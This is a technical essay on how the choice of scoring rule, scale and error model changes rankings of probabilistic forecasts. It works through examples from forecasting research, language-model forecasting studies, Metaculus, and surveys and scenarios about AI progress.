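Advance registration also lets forecasters know what they should report. A weighted sum of proper scores is proper, because an honest report gives the best expected value of every term. A rule that picks the forecaster who wins on the most scores is not guaranteed to be proper.

Ehm and colleagues agree with Patton that scorers should disclose the exact score if forecasters' rewards depend on it, and they note that Kaggle contests routinely do so. But a national weather service has many users with different costs, and some users keep their costs secret. They recommend Murphy diagrams for such cases. A scorer who publishes the whole diagram has little room to select favourable results, although a forecast's supporters could still quote only the thresholds that favour it.

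Registering a menu of error models does not determine which models belong on it. One scorer could register the normal, Laplace and Student-t models with a scale of 0.3, and another could register the three normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. Both could act in good faith and still report odds of about 4 to 1 for opposite forecasters. The outcomes would hardly help to choose between the menus, because if one error model applies to both forecasters, the ten misses are only 1.3 times as likely under the menu that favours B.

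## Whether the choice of score changes who wins

Patton's conditions for scores to agree are strict, but if scores usually agreed anyway, the dispute over error models would matter little in practice. Some older research suggested that they do. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, cite a 1970 study by Staël von Holstein which concluded that different scores produce essentially the same rankings. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, mentions a comparison of the Bank of England's inflation forecasts with those of outside forecasters, in which three proper scores ranked the two groups similarly.

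Later studies found larger disagreements. Some arise because scorers apply different penalties to the same forecasts, and others because they ask forecasters different questions.

### Local and non-local scores

A score is local if it depends only on the probability or density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The log score is local and CRPS is not. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, cites proofs that for continuous quantities the log score is the only smooth, proper score that is local in this sense, apart from rescaling it or adding a constant.

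Du compares two forecasters who are wrong in opposite ways. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both forecasters get the mean right, but one states too small a standard deviation and the other too large. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the penalties are as follows (lower is better):

| | Too narrow | Too wide | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, outcome 0 | 0.23 | 1.61 | Narrow |
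| Log score, outcome 2 | 8.23 | 2.11 | Wide |
| Log score, average | 2.23 | 1.74 | Wide |
| CRPS, outcome 0 | 0.12 | 0.47 | Narrow |
| CRPS, outcome 2 | 1.72 | 1.20 | Wide |
| CRPS, average | 0.61 | 0.66 | Narrow |

The wide forecast wins on the log score and the narrow one wins on CRPS, and more data would not change this. Under the log score, the narrow forecast loses 4.4 times as much when the outcome is 2 as it gains when the outcome is 0. Under CRPS, where the penalty for a large miss grows more slowly, the ratio is only 1.5. Du warns that the example does not show that the log score favours wide forecasts in general.

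Machete proves a related result for yes/no questions. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 90%, and two forecasters say 99% and 81%. Both are off by 9 percentage points, so their expected Brier scores are equal. Under the log score, the first does 0.144 nats worse on average than a forecast of 90%, and the second does 0.031 nats worse. When two errors are equal and opposite, the more uncertain forecast gets the better expected log score. Machete therefore recommends the log score for events such as droughts, where underestimating a rare danger is the worse mistake.

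The common claim that CRPS gives credit for probability placed near the outcome is roughly right for forecasts with a single peak, such as Ruth's, but Du shows that it can fail for others. The earlier forecast for next year's best benchmark result, with equal peaks near 40% and 80%, has a CRPS of 10.2 if the result is 40%. If the result is 60%, which was given practically no probability, the CRPS improves to 9.4. Any forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome is at its median, even if it gave that value no probability. A rival forecast with peaks at 20% and 60% would have a CRPS of 10.2 for an outcome of 60%, and so would lose to the first forecast. The log score would put the rival ahead by 49 nats.

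Du concludes that scorers should always include the log score. The example is a good reason not to rely on CRPS alone for forecasts with several peaks, but it doesn't show that someone who cares about distance needs the log score. If a firm's costs depend on how far demand is from its forecast, a forecast that was wrong by 20 points in either direction may have cost it no more than one that was right half the time and wrong by 40 the other half.

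### Hours and log-hours

The choice of scale can also change who wins. Suppose Ruth and Omar forecast an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ruth's median is 4 hours, Omar's is 20, and the outcome is 10. Both forecasts are lognormal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm, so each gives about a two-thirds chance that the outcome is within a factor of 1.65 of its median.

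| | Ruth | Omar | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS in hours (lower is better) | 4.4 | 6.7 | Ruth |
| CRPS in log-hours (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.45 | Omar |
| Log score in hours (higher is better) | −4.21 | −3.49 | Omar |
| Log score in log-hours (higher is better) | −1.90 | −1.19 | Omar |

Ruth's median is off by 6 hours and Omar's by 10, so CRPS favours Ruth when computed in hours. It favours Omar in log-hours, because his median is twice the outcome, whereas the outcome is 2.5 times Ruth's median.

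Omar's lead in log score is 0.72 nats on both scales, because the change of scale multiplies both forecasters' densities at the outcome by the same factor. Du proves that differences in log score stay the same under any smooth one-to-one change of scale. Du also gives an example in which CRPS favours one forecast of wind speed but favours the other when both are converted to wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed.

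The better scale depends on the purpose. As in the earlier example of county disease cases, CRPS on the original scale gives most weight to the largest numbers. Some researchers want this for epidemics, since most of the harm happens at the peaks. But *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023) points out that it gives little weight to spotting an upswing while case numbers are still low, and argues for transforming forecasts and outcomes, for example by taking logarithms, before scoring them. For AI capabilities that grow multiplicatively, CRPS in hours mostly reflects the quality of forecasts for the latest and most capable systems.

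### Ten people and 21 world events

Merkle and Steyvers tested how much the choice of score matters when evaluating people's probability forecasts of world events. Their data came from a website where members of the public chose which questions to answer. Few people had answered the same questions, but ten had all answered one set of 21 yes/no questions.

The scores came from a family with two parameters, α and β. As in Schervish's theorem, each score is a weighted total of the losses of users who act at different probability thresholds. The weight on threshold t is

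t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1)

Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. When α is larger than β, high thresholds count for more. These are the ranks of four of the ten people under three of the scores:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | α = 9, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

Each score produced a different winner. The rank correlation between the Brier score and the log score was only 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Forecaster 1 fell from third to last because they often gave extreme probabilities and were sometimes wrong. Forecaster 1's drop explains only part of the disagreement, since the correlation among the other nine forecasters was still only 0.38.

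All ten people answered the same questions and the scorers used the same probabilities, so the disagreement comes entirely from the scores. But with only ten people, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.5 to 0.7, and with only 21 questions, luck has a large effect on every ranking.

In a second test, Merkle and Steyvers took 624 people who had each answered at least eight questions and compared each person's forecasts with the average forecast of everyone who answered the same questions. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of the 624. Under the score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333, little more than half. This score mainly penalizes low probabilities for events that then happen. Those events were usually changes from the status quo, such as a new conflict, and the average was good at predicting that nothing would change but worse at predicting changes.

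Merkle and Steyvers chose this score to show how much the choice of score can change a conclusion, and they do not recommend it for general use. It is strictly proper, but it hardly distinguishes between probabilities from about 70% to 100%. When α and β were equal, as they are for the Brier and log scores, the crowd's average beat just over 80% of people. The log score had scrambled the ranking of ten individuals, but it made little difference to how the crowd compared with its members.

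They suggest first choosing the ratio α/(α + β), which represents how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. With that ratio fixed between 0.2 and 0.8, the other choices usually had little effect on the results. The log score was an exception in their data. Like the Brier score, it treats false alarms and misses symmetrically, but it gives far more weight to extreme thresholds, and it ranked the ten people very differently.

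### Fitting a model to its own score

The score also matters when it is used to fit a statistical model. In the simulations mentioned earlier, Martin and colleagues fitted the same model of financial returns using six different scores and tested each version on 5,000 new observations. When the model was correctly specified, the choice of score hardly mattered. The six versions differed by at most 0.008 nats on the log score and 0.002 on CRPS.

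They then simulated returns from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, while the model still assumed normal errors and a simpler pattern of volatility. The table shows three versions of the model. The lower-tail score is a form of the log score that uses the exact outcome only when it falls among the lowest 10% of returns. For other outcomes, it uses the total probability the forecast gave to the rest of the range.

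| Model fitted to | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) | Lower-tail score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −2.335 | 1.248 | −0.568 |
| CRPS | −2.452 | 1.233 | −0.625 |
| Lower-tail score | −2.752 | 2.120 | −0.520 |

Each version performed best on the score it was fitted to, but the version fitted to the lower tail had a CRPS about 70% worse than the others. With 30 degrees of freedom, which makes the errors nearly normal, the version fitted to the log score beat the one fitted to CRPS by only 0.003 nats on the log score, compared with 0.117 here.

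This advantage mostly disappeared when the model's mean was fixed at zero. The version fitted to the lower tail then scored −0.565 on the lower-tail score, and a version fitted to the upper tail scored −0.564. The simulations are consistent with Patton's theorem and suggest that the effect is small when the misspecification is mild.

### More capable language models

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, report a complete reversal. They asked language models to forecast simulated strategy games in which AI players' empires grow and sometimes collapse. Each model read a description of the game at one moment and predicted quantities such as a player's treasury, territory or population at seven later times. For some questions the models gave the probability of an event, and for matching questions they gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a quantity.

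They ranked the models by capability, using an index of results on many benchmarks, and correlated that ranking with the models' forecasting ranking. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to forecast better.

| Score | Questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Yes/no | +0.45 |
| CRPS | Numerical, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Brier score derived from percentiles | Numerical, four quantities that often decline | +0.50 |
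| CRPS | The same four quantities | −0.51 |

The top two rows compare answers to different questions, so either the score or the question could have caused the reversal. The bottom two rows use the same forecasts. Merrill and colleagues took the median outcome across the games as a threshold, used each model's percentiles to calculate the probability of a higher outcome, and gave that probability a Brier score, but the sign still reversed.

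The cause was the upper end of the forecasts, and the 10th percentiles contributed little. More capable models detected sooner that a quantity was growing fast and raised their 90th percentiles accordingly, so these percentiles were far too high when growth stopped.

A simple case shows how this can help one score and hurt the other. Suppose a quantity has an 80% chance of staying at 100 and a 20% chance of reaching 1,000. A bold forecaster gives 80% to 100 and 20% to 10,000. A cautious one gives 95% to 100 and 5% to 1,000. On the question "will it exceed 200?", the bold forecaster's 20% is exactly right, for an expected Brier score of 0.160 against 0.183 for the cautious one. But the bold forecaster also gives a 20% chance to exceeding every threshold from 1,000 to 10,000, which cannot happen. The extra CRPS from each forecaster's errors is

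bold: 0.20² × (10,000 − 1,000) = 360
cautious: 0.15² × (1,000 − 100) = 20

so the cautious forecaster wins easily. On a scale of powers of ten, the two ranges have the same length, and the figures become 0.040 and 0.023. The cautious forecaster still wins, but by a factor of 1.8 instead of 18.

Merrill and colleagues attribute the reversal to the scoring rule, since the forecasts are identical. But CRPS is the Brier score added up over every threshold, so the two scores apply the same penalty at each threshold and differ in which thresholds they count. In data on measles outbreaks, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds the researchers tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes. Their CRPS was worse, with a correlation of −0.40 at 16 weeks, which suggests that the damage came mainly from very high thresholds that few outcomes reached. Whether those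 thresholds should count depends on what the forecasts are for. A hospital deciding how many beds to buy would care about a 90th percentile that is ten times too high, whereas someone who only needs to know if cases will exceed last year's would not.

In the games, only 61% of outcomes on average fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. The more capable models came closer to 90% because their higher 90th percentiles covered more of the rare very large outcomes. They still scored worse on CRPS because outcomes more often stayed near the median, far below those percentiles. In one test on past inflation in Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that prices might stabilise, but its medians were about seven million times too high.

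The reversal also occurs only in certain kinds of data. In simulated epidemics, which grow exponentially until an intervention, the correlation under CRPS was −0.62. In series that grew linearly and then crashed, it was +0.61. For measles, it fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty weeks. It was also negative for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers had chosen those data because growth had broken down. They found no reversal for influenza, which grew less explosively.

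The correlation of −0.42 is uncertain because the main comparison includes only 28 models. Its 95% interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02, and without OpenAI's ten models the correlation is −0.37 and no longer statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out stronger models released since. Calculating CRPS required an assumption about the distribution between and beyond the five percentiles, and the researchers used straight lines. This choice is unlikely to explain the result, because they found a similar failure in an experiment with two sizes of Llama 3.1 that used sampled forecasts instead of percentiles.

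### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus bases its scores on the log score and adds a small error model. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, as it stood in September 2025, the site adds a uniform distribution with a height of 0.01 to every forecast of a continuous quantity. On this scale, a flat forecast over the question's whole range has a height of 1, so the addition amounts to about a 1% chance that the forecaster's distribution is useless and any value in the range is equally likely. Metaculus chose this 1% and applies it to all forecasters.

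Adding 0.0001 to each forecast's density at every percentage point from 0% to 100% makes little difference for ordinary outcomes. Omar's original lead over Ruth, when the outcome was 50%, falls from 1.30 nats to 1.29. But if the outcome had been 65%, more than six of Ruth's standard deviations above her mean, his lead would fall from 18.2 nats to 5.6. Without the addition, a single question like this could decide a long contest.

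The score is still proper for the distribution Metaculus evaluates, which includes the addition. A forecaster who wants that distribution to match their beliefs should submit a very slightly sharper one. If g is the density they believe, the best submission is about 1.01g − 0.01 wherever that is positive.

How much the added uniform density protects a forecaster from a complete miss depends on the range that the question's author chose. If the range were ten times as wide, the added density would be a tenth as large, and a complete miss would score another 2.3 nats worse relative to a forecaster whose distribution covered the outcome. The scale matters too, because a distribution uniform in hours is not uniform in log-hours. Adding the uniform density therefore slightly weakens the log score's independence of scale.

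Metaculus tournaments rank people by the sum of their Peer scores, which are based on the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Metaculus usually reduces a question's weight if it is highly correlated with others in the tournament. This simple adjustment for shared causes relies on the organisers' judgement of how strongly outcomes move together. Prizes are proportional to the square of a forecaster's total, so the incentive is not perfectly proper. Metaculus says the distortion is negligible for the top quarter of forecasters when a tournament has enough independent questions.

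An earlier analysis by Metaculus staff shows how these choices affected Metaculus's record on 64 yes/no questions and 88 continuous questions about AI. It compared two ways of combining forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to forecasters with good records, then makes the result more extreme because averages are usually too cautious.

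| | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, yes/no questions (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| CRPS, continuous questions (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |
| Log score, continuous questions (higher is better) | 0.969 | 0.842 | – |

CRPS and the log score both put the Community Prediction ahead on the continuous questions, but its lead was less clear on CRPS, where the gap was only 7%. A reader of the analysis thought the scores disagreed because they had assumed that a lower log score was better, but later corrected the mistake. One of the analysts explained that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and that making it more extreme had added to the problem. The log score could still get much worse on those questions, unlike CRPS, which the staff had rescaled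 to lie between 0 and 1. The analyst also argued against local scores, saying they probably add noise in practice despite their attractive theory.

The Metaculus Prediction scored better on the yes/no questions, and the Community Prediction scored better on the continuous ones. Because these were different questions, the reversal is not evidence that the Brier score and CRPS disagree. Making a forecast more extreme helps when the original is too cautious and hurts when it is overconfident, and the crowd may have been too cautious on the yes/no questions and overconfident on the continuous ones.

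The staff also concluded that forecasters did better on continuous questions than on yes/no questions, since 0.096 is much lower than 0.207. The two numbers are on the same scale, because the CRPS here is an average of Brier scores over all thresholds in a question's range. But many of those thresholds are easy. If a question's range were doubled and nobody gave the new half any probability, every forecaster's CRPS would halve, even though the forecasts were no better. Comparing each score with that of an uninformed forecast is somewhat fairer, and forecasters still did better on the continuous questions, with a 44% improvement against 17%. That comparison also depends on the range, since an uninformed forecast spreads its probability over all of it and scores worse when the range is needlessly wide.

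A critic called the Community Prediction's record on AI "near chance", based on a Brier score of 0.237 for a subset of the yes/no questions. The staff replied that the score for all 64 was 0.207, and that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than that on a question whose true probability was between 30% and 70%. In their simulations, the Community Prediction would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time even if its probabilities had been exactly right. Both sides used the Brier score, and their figures differed only because they included different questions.

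## Scoring people's forecasts of AI progress

Metaculus publishes its scoring formula and collects a full distribution for each numerical question. Most other attempts to score forecasts of AI progress rely on less information, such as a best guess, an optional range or a written scenario, so the scorer has to assume more about the forecaster's uncertainty.

### The AI Digest surveys

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress up to the end of 2025. It reached its 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research institute that analysed the results, reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

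The survey had seven numerical questions, which also ran on Metaculus, and four yes/no questions. For the numerical questions, respondents gave a best guess and could add an 80% interval. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, chose the survey's scoring method. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the group forecast as the median of the individual medians.

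| Question | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
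| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% of 111 |

The group's forecasts were roughly right on most benchmarks, far too low on annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) and far too high on public concern.

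Taking a median needs no error model, and the result is the same in dollars or in logarithms of dollars. But deciding which miss was worst requires a common scale. In percentage points, the miss on public concern is 1.4, compared with 20 on Cybench. As a ratio, the public concern miss is the worst of the seven, because the forecast was 3.2 times the outcome. The OSWorld miss of 12.6 points is nearly twice the SWE-bench miss of 7.1. On the log-odds scale, ln[p/(1 − p)], the two are almost equal, at 0.57 and 0.55, because a system that goes from 81% to 88% has to solve more than a third of the problems it still fails.

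Scores also depend on how outcomes are decided. Epoch AI originally listed the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the group's miss and quadrupled its squared error. The median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, AI Digest expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, but Epoch AI's later table counts it as a "yes". The group had also given 60% and 65% to higher ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and both happened. Its average Brier score is 0.14 on those two questions and 0.26 with the weapons question included, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

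AI Digest's leaderboard ranks more than 400 forecasters, with scores from about −6 to 2. Neither Epoch AI's analysis nor the AI Futures Project's account of the ranking gives the formula. It can't be a plain Brier score or CRPS, because neither can produce both positive and negative scores. It could be a log score, or any score that compares a forecaster with the other respondents.

The formula matters because most respondents gave no usable interval. On RE-Bench, 380 people made a forecast but only 149 gave a valid interval. To use a log score, the scorer would have had to invent a spread for the other 231, applying a fixed error model to about 60% of the forecasts. A score based only on best guesses would have avoided this but ignored the intervals people did give. The scorer also had to decide how to treat skipped questions, since every question was optional.

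Respondents did not all have the same information either. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The AI Futures Project therefore also ranks its staff among people who answered in the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, came 41st out of 413 overall and 8th out of the 138 who answered before the o3 announcement. Lifland kept his entry anonymous because he was also in charge of deciding the outcomes.

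Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. On the benchmark questions, their mean scores were −0.014 and +0.059, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). That test assumes respondents are independent, but they all forecast the same five benchmarks in the same year, so even a very small p-value would have been weak evidence of which group would do better in another year.

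The intervals have the same limitation, because there were only seven outcomes. Overall, 702 of 906 intervals (77%) contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. If revenue had grown as people expected, nearly all the revenue intervals would probably have contained it, and the overall share would have been above 80%. The people who added intervals may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

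AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work). The questions are again optional, and final scoring has to wait until the end of the year.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) turns each quantitative miss into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. The overall pace for 2025 was about 65%. A simple way to calculate a pace is

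pace = (actual value − starting value)/(predicted value − starting value)

In the scenario, the top SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so by this formula the pace was 2.5/13, or 0.19.

A small change in the starting value can change the pace considerably. The starting value of 72% matches the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3. AI Digest did not count that score because o3 was allowed five attempts per problem. It put the best eligible result in spring 2025 at 70%. Starting from 70%, the pace is 4.5/15, or 0.30.

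The starting value mattered even more for uplift, which got a pace of only 17%. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. Uplift then grew about as fast as they had expected, but from a lower level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, while it actually rose from 1.05 to 1.35. With 1.3 as the starting value, the formula gives a pace of 0.05/0.30, or 17%, even though uplift rose by 0.30, as predicted. The low pace in this example comes entirely from the error in the starting level.

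The pace grade works best if every metric follows the predicted path at one common speed, with some noise. Each ratio then estimates that speed, and averaging the ratios reduces the noise. The unweighted mean is the best estimate if the errors in the ratios are normal and equally large for every metric, but they probably differ in size. A measurement error of 2 points changes the ratio by 0.15 if the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points, but by only 0.04 if it predicted a gain of 50.

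The type of average matters too. Lifland says that the grade of 80% for company finances was the average of a revenue pace and a valuation pace, and that the valuation pace was 44%. The revenue pace must then have been about 116%. Three ways of combining them give different answers:

| What the scorer averages | Combined pace | Errors for which this is the natural average |
|---|---|---|
| The two paces | 80% | Normal errors in speed |
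| Their logarithms | 71% | Lognormal errors in speed |
| The time taken relative to the prediction | 64% | Normal errors in time taken |

If the aim is to predict when later events will happen, averaging the time taken is at least as natural as averaging the speed.

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averages over categories range from 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, and the AI Futures Project prefers the category averages so that these seven do not dominate. This choice is reasonable, but it accounts for more of the apparent shortfall than many readers of the headline figure would guess.

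For one metric, the time horizon at an 80% success rate, it was unclear what the prediction had been. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the group had shown on a graph, which contained an error.

The AI Futures Project then used the 65% figure to adjust its scenario. *AI 2027* had AI progressing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expects slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

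This extrapolation assumes that the delay will keep growing in proportion to time. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, instead described progress as roughly one month behind the scenario. About six months had passed since the scenario's publication, so a one-month delay corresponds to 5/6 of the scenario's pace. The early data fit a constant delay and a constant pace equally well, but for an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication, a constant delay predicts 25 months and a constant pace predicts about 29.

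Neither method accounts for how uncertain the forecasters were. *AI 2027* describes a single path, so it would get the same pace whether the forecasters thought that path very likely or just one possibility among many.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger effort to collect forecasts that can later be checked. Every month the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert expects that by 2030 AI will use 7% of US electricity and assist with 18% of US working hours.

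Nobody can score forecasts for 2030 yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute has assessed an earlier tournament on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025 and compares subject experts with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

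Two groups of forecasters can be equally accurate and still both be badly wrong. The two groups here both underestimated AI progress, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

The panel's forecasts can also be checked before any outcome is known. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the first wave. If someone's probability for a fixed event makes full use of what they know, they cannot expect to revise it in a particular direction. Repeated revisions in the same direction, across many unrelated questions, would therefore suggest that forecasters respond too slowly to new evidence. This test requires no assumption about the shape of errors, but it needs far more than one revision.

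The Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for AI progress to its panelists and asked what share of the panel would later say that each one best matched reality. The institute's report at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A reader objected in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that a predicted vote share is not a probability, and the institute then changed the wording.

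Turning a vote share into a probability requires an error model. Suppose a panelist predicts that 55% of the panel will choose the faster of two scenarios. If the errors in such predictions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the faster scenario has a 95% chance of winning a majority. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance is 69%. A scorer who treated the 55% as a probability would give the panelist a Brier score of 0.20 if the faster scenario won, compared with 0.002 for a forecast of 95%. The scorer could avoid this by comparing the predicted share directly with the actual share.

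*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes the same question for a different reason. It argues that even the slowest scenario was optimistic, for example about household robots, so the panelists might have forecast slower progress if the institute had asked differently. No scoring formula can correct for this, because it affects the forecasts themselves.

### Intervals that cannot all be right

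In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini detected overconfidence in forecasts without waiting for their outcomes. He had asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, with 90% intervals for numerical quantities. One question was what percentage of human participants the best available AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. The readers' intervals for this question were so narrow, and so different from each other, that no possible answer was inside more than half of them.

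If the intervals had been well calibrated, about 90% of them on average should have contained the answer. Their average chance of containing it was at most 50%, whatever the true distribution of the outcome. This also limits how many readers can have been right about their own uncertainty. If a share s of the intervals each had a true 90% chance of containing the answer, then 0.9s could be no more than 0.5, so s is at most 56%. This argument requires no error model, but it doesn't show which readers were overconfident.

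Counting how many intervals contain the outcome works as a check on a group but not as a score for individuals. As Carlini notes, anyone could have answered 0 to 100 and been certain to be right. The pinball score solves this problem. A 90% interval from l to u states the 5th and 95th percentiles, and adding their two penalties and multiplying by 20 gives

interval score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance from the outcome to the interval, if it is outside)

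An interval from 0 to 100 always scores 100. An interval from 80 to 95 scores 15 if the outcome is inside it and 95 if the outcome is 99, because each point of miss adds 20. The narrower interval does worse than the 0 to 100 interval only if it misses by more than 4.25 points. The penalty of 20 per point comes from the requested 90% coverage, not from a belief about how often large misses happen.

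### From three percentiles to a curve

AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, even though she predicted annualized revenue of about $17 billion, when the outcome was about $30 billion, and was too optimistic on most benchmarks. Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks, published new forecasts with percentiles on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Her median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion.

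The pinball score uses these numbers as they are. If revenue turns out to be $400 billion, her total penalty, in billions of dollars, is

0.2 × (400 − 60) + 0.5 × (400 − 110) + 0.8 × (400 − 300) = 68 + 145 + 80 = 293

To calculate a log score, the scorer needs a density at $400 billion, which Cotra did not give. One possible curve is a two-piece lognormal, which uses one spread below the median and another above it. The 20th and 80th percentiles of a normal distribution are 0.842 standard deviations from its median, so the spreads on the scale of natural logarithms are

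below the median: ln(110/60)/0.842 = 0.72
above the median: ln(300/110)/0.842 = 1.19

This curve matches all three percentiles, but so do many others. They differ most above $300 billion, where Cotra put 20% of her probability without saying how it was distributed. The table compares four possible tails. The log scores use the density per billion dollars, and higher scores are better.

| Tail above $300 billion | Chance of more than $800 billion | Log score at $400 billion | Log score at $800 billion |
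|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal with spread 1.19 | 4.8% | −7.67 | −9.16 |
| Power law, with a chance of 60/y of exceeding y | 7.5% | −7.89 | −9.27 |
| Exponential, averaging $100 billion above $300 billion | 0.1% | −7.21 | −11.21 |
| Uniform, ending at $500 billion | 0 | −6.91 | Minus infinity |

In every row, the pinball score is 293 for an outcome of $400 billion and 893 for one of $800 billion. The log score at $800 billion falls by 2 nats if the scorer replaces the lognormal tail with the exponential one, and it falls to minus infinity if the scorer uses the uniform one.

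The choice of tail can also change which forecaster scores better. Suppose Omar states a full distribution for the same quantity, a lognormal with a median of $150 billion and a spread of 0.8. If revenue is $800 billion, his log score is −9.57. Cotra beats him by 0.41 nats if the scorer gives her the lognormal tail, but loses by 1.64 nats if the scorer gives her the exponential one. Omar wins on the pinball score with either tail, by 874 to 893 (lower is better).

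The choice of curve also affects scores between the stated percentiles. At $200 billion, the two-piece lognormal and a uniform density between $110 billion and $300 billion give log scores within 0.07 nats of each other, but at $111 billion they differ by 0.65 nats. The two-piece lognormal's density also drops abruptly by 40% at the median. An outcome of $109 billion would therefore score about half a nat better than one of $111 billion, although nothing in Cotra's forecast suggests such a drop. A smoother curve through the same percentiles could remove it, but the scorer would still have to choose that curve.

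A scorer could avoid drawing a curve by using only the probabilities that Cotra gave, but some different forecasts would then get the same score. Her percentiles divide the possible outcomes into four ranges with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, so an outcome above $300 billion, her 80th percentile, would score ln 0.2, or −1.61. Anyone else who gave a 20th, 50th and 80th percentile would also score −1.61 for an outcome above their own 80th percentile, even if that percentile was $120 billion. The scorer could instead use the same ranges for everyone, but would then need a curve to estimate most people's probabilities for those ranges.

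The pinball score cannot distinguish a forecaster who sees a 7.5% chance of revenue above $800 billion from one who sees almost none. A scorer who cares about extreme outcomes should therefore ask for a more extreme percentile. Cotra's 95th percentile would be about $780 billion under the lognormal tail and about $440 billion under the exponential tail, so asking her for it would have shown which tail fit her forecast better. The scorer must also still choose whether to score in dollars or logarithms, though that choice does not concern the shape of her distribution.

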